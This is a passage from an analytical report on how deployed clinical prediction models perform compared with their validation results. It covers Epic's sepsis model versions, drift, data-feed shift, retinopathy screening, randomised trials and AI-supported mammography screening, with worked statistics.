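Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model does nothing except give a high score to any patient with a blood culture order. Among 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis, and doctors order cultures for 45 of them and for 100 of the other 950. On complete records, counting ties as half, the model's AUROC is about 0.90, an excellent result. Before doctors order any cultures, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the model has no ability to predict sepsis.

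Leakage explains only part of the drop in Michigan. Earlier predictions are also harder because the record contains less. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On a rough reading, 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from the difficulty of early prediction and the other 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians' behaviour.

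The method may also have somewhat understated the model's performance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Patients without sepsis could therefore contribute many more scores, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. This could help explain why a model that carried real information ended up slightly below 0.5.

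Results from Texas support the same conclusion without relying on that method. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 at two public emergency departments in Houston, with 145,885 encounters in 2023. Among the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half got the alert only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The PPV was 31.4% if an alert counted as correct when sepsis occurred at any point in the stay, and 7.6% if sepsis had to occur within six hours, the window Epic recommended.

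Clinicians' judgement can also enter a model through the label, the record of who had sepsis. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) argued that it is circular to define sepsis by a set of clinical criteria and then give the model those same criteria as inputs. They proposed asking the attending doctors each day whether the patient had sepsis and using their answers as the label.

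The most common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires worsening organ function plus a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated never counts as a case. The recorded time of onset can also be late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that correctly predicts that onset six hours ahead might still alert clinicians after they would have started antibiotics.

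### Version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work on a new model in February 2021, months before the first Michigan paper appeared. It released version 2 in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before use, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Version 2 also replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

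Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 at four US health systems. They used scores from 227,091 encounters just after each system switched to it. By the Sepsis-3 definition, 3.3% of the encounters involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own validation at three sites. Because alert thresholds differ between hospitals, the researchers set each hospital's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

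| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first action | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The AUROC gap had closed, with Michigan just below Epic's range, Oregon inside it and the other two above it. Version 2's AUROC also fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so it seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions.

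Version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and version 2 scored higher at every one. This comparison is better evidence of progress than one with the 0.63 from 2021, because the 2021 study covered admitted patients and used a different definition of sepsis. The new study included everyone who visited the emergency department, most of whom were not very ill.

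Adding emergency visits has a large effect on AUROC in the data from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained version 2 on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, then ran it silently at the system's nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 new encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis.

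Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's, and the number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The 0.09 difference in AUROC is close to what Yu and colleagues called a substantial fall for imaging models on outside data, but here the model and the patients were the same.

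They report that performance under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they removed scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. This is weak evidence against leakage, because their version of Sepsis-3 already dated onset to the first culture or antibiotic, which left few scores to remove. The lactate test was not part of that definition, and when they removed scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Wong and colleagues dated onset to when patients met the full criteria, so their small losses are better evidence that version 2 can predict sepsis before anyone acts on it.

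Some features of the four-site study probably make version 2 look better than it is. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients and had never run it untuned. The alerts were live, so a nurse who responded to one might have ordered a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong and colleagues found the sepsis rate did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. They also excluded patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count result, since Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases there, although no model could have given much warning for patients who were already septic within an hour of arriving.

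The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer.

### One score per stay, or every score

The headline AUROCs for both versions treat each hospital stay as a single prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They ran version 2 silently at Tufts Medicine's three Boston-area hospitals for 31,951 hospitalisations between August and October 2024. Unlike the other teams, they used the standard version without local training.

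When the researchers scored each hospitalisation once, the AUROC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range. They then scored individual predictions. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff don't keep seeing the same warning. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

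A simplified example with two patients shows how this happens. Anna develops sepsis 20 hours after admission, and her score passes the threshold at hours 10, 11 and 15. Ben never develops sepsis, but his score passes the threshold five hours in a row before he goes home. The usual method takes Anna's highest score from the eight hours before her sepsis began and Ben's highest score from his whole stay. Anna counts as one correct flag and Ben as one false alarm, so the PPV is 50%.

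The staff see eight alerts. Only Anna's at hour 15 comes within eight hours of sepsis, so the PPV is 12.5%. If the hospital mutes repeats for eight hours, her alert at hour 10 silences the ones at hours 11 and 15, and Ben's first alert silences his other four. The staff now see two alerts, and neither counts as correct. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms at Tufts also silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the event in patients who developed sepsis.

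The per-hospitalisation method has other biases. It selects which of Anna's scores to count based on when her sepsis began, which nobody on the ward could have known. Most patients without sepsis at Tufts also had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

The per-prediction method also has problems. It counts Anna's alert at hour 10 as false, although a doctor who examined her then might have caught the infection early. Its result also depends on the window. Tuttle and colleagues say that neither method settles the question. Counting one flag per stay may be reasonable for a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watchlist, but a hospital that interrupts a nurse with each alert should count every alert.

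Other teams found a much smaller drop when they scored each prediction. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window, compared with 0.89 per encounter. Wong and colleagues got between 0.75 and 0.86 with a four-hour window. Local training may explain part of the difference, as may the averaging at Tufts, which compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis there began within 12 hours of admission, so a method that pools predictions from all hours could reward a model for little more than identifying new arrivals. The 0.62 therefore comes from one hospital group, using a model without local training and a strict method, and should not be applied to every user of version 2.

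### Why most alerts are still false

The PPV was low in every test of version 2, mostly because so few patients develop sepsis. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence))

At Michigan the sensitivity was 0.60, the specificity 0.83 and the incidence 4.1%. Correct alerts make up 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.025 of all encounters, and false alerts make up 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.163. The PPV is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.163), or about 0.13. The model flagged roughly 800 of the 1,345 people with sepsis and 5,300 of the 31,297 without it.

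The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 23 times as many patients without sepsis as with it. Differences in prevalence also explain why MetroHealth had a lower PPV than Oregon despite having the best AUROC of the four sites. Only 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's.

Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a good balance between useful warnings and alert fatigue, in which staff ignore alerts because so many are wrong. To reach that PPV while still catching 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to cut its false alarm rate among patients without sepsis from 17% to 1.7%. Dutta and colleagues found that the PPV of their locally trained model did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

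These figures count each patient once. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, it took 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own validation of version 2 had found a PPV of 0.14 to 0.20 at a sensitivity of 0.60, close to the 0.13 to 0.26 in the four-site study. A hospital that looked at the PPV as well as the AUROC would have had a fair idea of the workload, though not of whether the alerts save lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

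Michigan tested both versions, and the results show how little can be learned about alerts from the AUROC. Between the 2021 and 2026 studies, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and the share of sepsis cases caught, among those the studies counted, rose from 33% to 60%. The specificity was 83% both times. The PPV rose only from 12% to 13% because sepsis was less common in the later study, at 4.1% of encounters compared with 7% of hospitalisations in the earlier one. At the earlier incidence, version 2 would have had a PPV of about 21%. The model had clearly improved, but someone who correctly forecast its 2026 AUROC in 2021 could not have worked out from that number that seven in eight flagged patients would still not have sepsis.

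## Silent runs and follow-up: the same model on old and new patients

Michigan's two sepsis studies differed in more than the model version, so the rise in AUROC between them has several possible causes. The reason for a change in score is easier to see when the model stays fixed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a fixed model at the same hospital system. Their model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after a course of antibiotics.

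### One model, three datasets

The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a patient has had a particular drug. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 and then froze it. From 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021 they ran it silently, and it produced a new risk score each day for every eligible inpatient. Their retrospective test used stored records from the same months a year earlier.

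The performance gap between the two tests has two causes. Patients and hospital routines changed between the two years, which Ötles and colleagues call temporal shift. The data also reached the model by a different route, which they call infrastructure shift. To separate the two effects, they pulled the live-year patients' records from the hospital's research database after the year ended and ran the frozen model on them again.

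| Data | Hospital stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The 2020–21 database score appears in both parts of the gap, subtracted in one and added in the other, so it cancels out of the sum:

gap = time shift + infrastructure shift

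0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The time shift is negative, so the model ranked the new year's patients slightly better than the old year's when both sets of data came from the database. Ötles and colleagues suspect that the pandemic made the task easier. Stricter hygiene may have prevented infections that patients would have caught on the ward, so a larger share of the remaining infections depended only on how vulnerable the patient already was. Events in another year could have lowered the score. The infrastructure shift of 0.016 is how much the score fell when the model used live data instead of the database for the same patients.

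All of these differences are small compared with the noise. Only 157 patients in the first year and 188 in the second had the infection, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The data are consistent with a model that did better live, and also with a loss that Yu and colleagues' review of imaging algorithms would have classed as modest. The infrastructure shift was not statistically significant either. The team resampled each dataset separately to get these intervals, but the two datasets used to measure the infrastructure shift describe the same patients, so the interval for that shift may be too wide.

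Calibration showed the opposite pattern. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It worsened by 0.025, and about 0.023 of that came from the passage of time. The starting value was already poor, because only 0.6% of patients were infected and predicting zero risk for every patient would have scored about 0.006. The model's risk scores were useful for ranking patients but should not have been read as probabilities.

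The model's AUROC dropped by 0.011, but its PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6% at the same threshold. Staff using the model would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one infection, up from 28, an increase of over a third.

### How live data differ from stored data

The research database is a cleaned-up copy of the health record. Software fills most of it in two steps, and new entries take between a day and a week to arrive. That is too slow for a daily risk score, so the team built another route that delivered data on drugs, vital signs and ward locations within eight hours.

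Fresh data are more likely to change. A doctor may order a drug in the morning and cancel it by lunchtime, and a model that reads the record in between will count the order. The flag for an abnormal blood result can appear up to a day after the result. The two routes also translated the same ward codes differently, which the team could fix by using the same code for both. The live system did not run on 10 of the 356 days.

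Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 6,178 differed between the two routes at least once, but only 1,612 differed more than 1% of the time. Most of these differences hardly mattered. To find the ones that did, Ötles and colleagues took the data from the first half of the live year, when the model's AUROC was 0.769. They replaced one group of inputs at a time with the database's version and recalculated the AUROC.

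Replacing the patients' medication history from earlier hospital stays raised the AUROC by 0.018, to 0.787. No other group of data raised it nearly as much. Drugs given during the current stay added 0.005 and ward locations 0.003, while replacing the vital signs lowered the AUROC slightly. The gain from the medication history is about as large as the whole infrastructure shift, although the two figures cover different periods.

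The record of which drugs a patient took last month can be incomplete or change later. When a patient who finished antibiotics in hospital three days ago is readmitted, the database may not yet hold the earlier stay, so the team had to fill such gaps from the live tables. The model also counted drugs only from inpatient stays, and the code that marks a past stay as inpatient can change afterwards. The team made the model less sensitive to such revisions by switching from drugs that doctors had ordered to drugs that nurses had given.

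The same design would work for a benchmark of general AI. A tester could give a model a software task with all the records from the finished project, then repeat the task with only the information a worker would have had at the start. The difference between the two scores would be an infrastructure shift, and the tester could measure it without waiting for new tasks.

### Drift in models that nobody changed

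Ötles and colleagues followed their model for one year. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation put them into routine use. Nobody altered the systems' parameters, inputs or alert thresholds during that time. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

| System | AUROC before use | First six months | After six months | Calibration slope before use | Slope after six months |
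|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.07, about the usual gap between an imaging algorithm's internal and external scores. Systems A, B and C lost only 0.01 in the first six months, so a hospital that checked them once, soon after launch, would have found nothing wrong with how they ranked patients.

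Calibration had already worsened by then. A calibration slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, so patients with high scores fall ill less often than predicted and those with low scores more often. System A later had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both come from the same fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had a real risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%. These errors matter because System A uses predicted risk to choose which patients go on a list for urgent review.

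Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened most when more inputs were missing at prediction time, typically recent vital signs and blood tests still in progress. Worse calibration had a similar association with data delays, but almost none with changes in patient demographics. This fits the Michigan result, where the data feed harmed the ranking more than the change of year did. However, it is a correlation over time within a few systems, and something else, such as a reorganisation of the wards, could have caused both the missing inputs and the worse predictions.

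The 0.02 to 0.07 range can't be taken as a general rate of decay. All four systems belonged to one organisation, so they shared its software and probably much of its staff, and a single change to the laboratory system could have affected several of them at once. They are closer to one observation than to four. Kopanitsa also left out systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, which may have been the best maintained or may have drifted so badly that they needed intervention. Kopanitsa warns against treating the effect sizes as universal. The stronger finding is probably that calibration worsened before ranking did in most of the systems.

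This kind of drift matters less to a forecaster, who follows a series of models, but a new model in the same hospital would be missing the same inputs.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Another possible cause of the decline is that the systems worked. Systems A and B prompted staff to act, and Kopanitsa points out that once a model influences treatment, later outcomes partly reflect that influence. If staff respond to a warning and prevent the event, the warning is counted as a false alarm.

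The hypothetical ward from the start of the report shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, 50 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model flags 40 of them along with 95 others. Suppose staff respond to each alert, and early treatment prevents sepsis in some or all of the 40. An auditor then scores the model against the recorded outcomes.

| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents all |
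|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| AUROC, using only alert or no alert | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The model's predictions are identical in all three columns. In the last one, every patient who could be saved by acting on those predictions has been saved. The only sepsis left on the ward is in patients the model missed, so the audit scores it below chance. Retraining on those records would make things worse, since the new model would learn that patients who look like the 40 are safe. Kopanitsa cites Day and colleagues (2026), who found that the success of one clinical algorithm had made it harder to retrain.

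Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the *C. difficile* study, a patient counted as infected only if a clinician suspected the infection and sent a stool sample. Live alerts might have led clinicians to test more of the flagged patients and find infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The silent run ruled out both effects.

Prevention probably explains little of the decline in systems A and B. The share of patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% for the deterioration model and between 6.4% and 7.0% for the sepsis model, so large numbers of averted cases are unlikely. But the study did not model feedback, so this remains uncertain. Tracking missing inputs and delays, as Kopanitsa recommends, gives an early warning that doesn't depend on outcomes, but it can't show whether patients are better off. To find that out, a hospital needs to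 compare them with similar patients whose doctors don't see the alerts.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Feedback is much less of a problem when the model reads an image of a disease that is already there. Diabetic retinopathy, for example, is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if not treated in time. Specialists can grade a photograph long after the software did, and no treatment in between will change what the photograph shows. Researchers have also tested two systems that detect the disease, first on stored images and then in clinics, which makes this one of the best-documented cases in medicine.

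*Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (Abràmoff and Lou, 2016) reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 96.8%, a specificity of 87.0% and an AUROC of 0.980 on a public set of images from 874 people. The company behind it, IDx, then paid for a trial at ten US primary care sites, and an outside firm locked the software and held the results. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Sensitivity was 87.2% (173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease), and specificity was 90.7%.

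Sensitivity fell by almost ten percentage points, while specificity rose by nearly four. Sensitivity fell partly because the test was harder. For the stored images, the experts had graded the same photographs the software analyzed. In the trial, they graded three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, so the software could be marked wrong for missing damage outside its own pictures. Professional photographers took the experts' pictures, while the software's were taken by clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and had received four hours of training. Abràmoff and colleagues add that recruiting people as they came to the clinic reduced the selection bias common in laboratory studies.

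The errors were mostly in milder disease. The system detected 37 of the 38 people whose sight was under threat according to the photographs. In earlier studies that used the same standard, eye doctors examining patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR based partly on the trial. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency had authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

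Thailand had only around 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes when Google began testing its software there. Google's researchers watched nurses use the software in eleven clinics and interviewed them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede, a user experience researcher at Google Health, called for similar evaluations in clinics before anyone deploys such technology widely.

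The accuracy study that followed, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed 7,651 patients screened with the software at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both.

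The largest follow-up comes from southern India, where the software had screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had US eye doctors grade one photograph from each. They also collected the system's earlier results, so the old and new results can be compared for sight-threatening disease.

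| Where and how | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, stored images, first screening round | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thailand, stored images, second screening round | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| Thailand, live screening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, sample from routine use | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The live sensitivities fall inside the retrospective range or just above it, and specificity is about three points lower. For more advanced disease, sensitivity in the Indian sample was 97.0%. The software graded the four missed cases as moderate, which still triggered a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease was sent to a specialist.

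These figures cover only photographs that could be graded, and Brant and colleagues kept only those on which all three doctors reached agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, while the doctors rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the software rejected about a third. The programme refers anyone whose photograph it can't grade, and a rough count from the published figures suggests that about half of all referrals came from ungradable photographs rather than signs of disease. A forecaster with only the sensitivity and specificity would have predicted the software's accuracy well but badly underestimated the number of people it would send to hospital.

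In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the software could grade 96.1% of participants, but staff needed more than one attempt for about a third of them and used eye drops to widen the pupils of almost a quarter. The camera also matters. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a test of a later version with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, for which the system's makers enrolled new patients at eight US practices in 2023.

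Apart from the rejected photographs, these systems lost less accuracy than many models based on health records. Ötles and colleagues suggest this is partly because imaging data differ very little between development and the clinic. A stored photograph is the same kind of file as a new one, and nobody revises it later.

A recent model for lung tissue slides fits this explanation. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs on stored biopsy slides of 0.936 for internal data and 0.916 for an outside hospital. On 1,357 consecutive new patients, the average was 0.923. That average covers 11 tasks, including some on surgical samples, so its difference from the earlier averages is not a true performance gap. The new patients also came from a hospital that had supplied the internal test data, so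 the study did not test the model prospectively at a new hospital.

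## Randomised trials and other studies of patient outcomes

Most published randomised trials of clinical AI report success, which seems at odds with how often scores fall on outside and live data.

### How often trials succeed

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials, published between January 2018 and November 2023, in which an AI tool affected how clinicians managed patients. In 70 of them (81%), the AI did well on the primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance as the main test. In 65 of the 70, it was significantly better than the alternative. The other five were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the alternative by no more than a limit set in advance.

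| Comparison | Trials | Significantly better | Non-inferior | No significant effect | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with AI against clinicians without | 58 | 46 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| AI against routine care | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AI alone against clinicians | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Most retrospective studies compare AI alone with clinicians, but only eight of the trials did. The trials usually tested whether doctors do better with the tool than without it, and doctors can ignore bad advice.

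The primary endpoint measured diagnosis in 46 of the trials, such as how many polyps a doctor found. In 18 it measured the management of care, such as the time a patient's blood pressure stayed in the target range. In 15 it concerned patients' symptoms or behaviour, and in seven it concerned doctors' decisions. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 trials were single-centre. If 3% of patients die, a trial of that size will have about 11 deaths, far too few to show whether a tool saves lives.

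Two reviews from 2026 report slightly lower success rates. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, searched up to January 2026 and included 54 trials, of which 40 (74%) were positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative. Their criteria differed from Han and colleagues', so the fall from 81% to 74% does not show a trend. Results were least consistent for tools that predict events or recommend decisions, such as sepsis alerts. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found a significant benefit in 22 of 31 heart trials (71%), mostly on measures of process. They rated only seven of the 31 at low risk of bias.

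Publication bias could account for much of this success. Suppose researchers finish 200 trials and AI helps in half of them. If they publish 90 of the 100 favourable results and 21 of the 100 unfavourable ones, 81% of the published trials will be favourable. Nobody knows the real publication rates. Han and colleagues cite a review of 627 registered trials of AI tools in which only nine were readily identifiable as published, but many of the others were probably still running.

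Trials are expensive, so developers are more likely to run one when earlier results look good and the tool has an endpoint it can plausibly improve. Gastroenterology supplied 37 of Han and colleagues' 86 trials. Four groups ran 24 of those 37, and three of the four are companies that make the equipment. We can therefore infer little from an 81% success rate among tools that reached a published trial about the chances of a tool that a hospital picks from a catalogue.

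Counting trials also gives a small trial as much weight as a huge one. Of the 1.69 million patients in Ong and colleagues' review, 92% came from one British trial of a programme that trained staff to use AI stethoscopes, which listen for signs of heart disease, in routine care. The trial found no significant effect. The rate of newly recorded heart failure was 0.94 times the rate without the programme (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Yet a Nigerian trial of 1,195 women had found that an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of identifying pregnancy-related weak pumping of the heart. The Nigerian researchers measured what the device picked up in the women they enrolled, whereas the British researchers measured diagnoses across 1.55 million people, most of whom had presumably never been examined with it. Even an excellent stethoscope might therefore have barely changed the British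 total.

### Breast screening

AI for reading mammograms did poorly against radiologists in the best retrospective studies and then did well in a large trial. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence for the UK National Screening Committee. It found 12 studies, none of them prospective. Three large studies ran AI on stored mammograms from 79,910 women and compared its results with the radiologists' original decisions. Of the 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding jointly, which is close to normal practice in Europe.

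In all five smaller studies, by contrast, AI was more accurate than a single radiologist. But 520 of the 1,086 women in these studies had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 at an ordinary screening session, and the radiologists read the images in a laboratory. Freeman and colleagues rated the studies at high risk of bias. *ESR Essentials* describes a similar pattern in a later review. AI had a higher AUROC than radiologists in laboratory studies (0.87 against 0.81) but only matched the decisions radiologists had made in real screening.

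The large studies were themselves biased against AI. A woman has a biopsy only if a radiologist calls her back. If AI flags a small cancer that the original radiologist missed, nobody takes a biopsy, and unless the cancer is found during the follow-up period, the records list her as healthy and the AI's correct answer counts as a false alarm. But if the radiologist spots a cancer, the biopsy confirms it. Some of the shortfall in the 34 systems may therefore have come from how researchers decided who had cancer, and retrospective data can't show how much.

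The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoided this problem because radiologists could act on what the AI found. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

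*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next scheduled one.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
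|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI (confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening met the criterion for non-inferiority, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

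Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval, so finding extra cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The AI group had 420 cancers and the other group 355, although participants were assigned at random. Chance could explain some of the difference of 65, but probably not all of it. The AI must have brought forward some cancers that would otherwise have appeared at a later screen, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, still with 82 in the interval, its sensitivity would have been 77%. So roughly half of the gain comes from finding extra cancers and the other half from having fewer interval cancers, and the difference in interval cancers was not significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position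 paper by an expert panel, counts the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should settle the matter, since cancers that AI found early should not appear in them.

In an earlier analysis, AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. If the software gives its top score to one mammogram in ten, the triage rule requires 110 readings per 100 mammograms instead of 200, a cut of 45%, so the rule accounts for nearly all the saving.

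The change of role explains much of the turnaround. Suppose that among 100 women with cancer, a radiologist working alone would find 74 cases and the AI alone would find 70, including 12 that the radiologist misses. The AI alone does worse than the radiologist, but if the radiologist looks at the AI's marks and accepts half of those 12, the radiologist finds 80. How often the AI is right where the radiologist is wrong matters more here than whether the AI is more accurate overall, and a comparison of overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

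Real mammograms seem to follow this pattern. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), a study of stored screening mammograms, reports that the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of the interval cancers, although radiologists had cleared those women. Having a radiologist read every image, as in MASAI, also protects against the AI's misses. Freeman and colleagues describe three studies of triage in which no radiologist would read the low-risk mammograms. The software would have removed about half the women from the queue, along with 10%, 4% and 0% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

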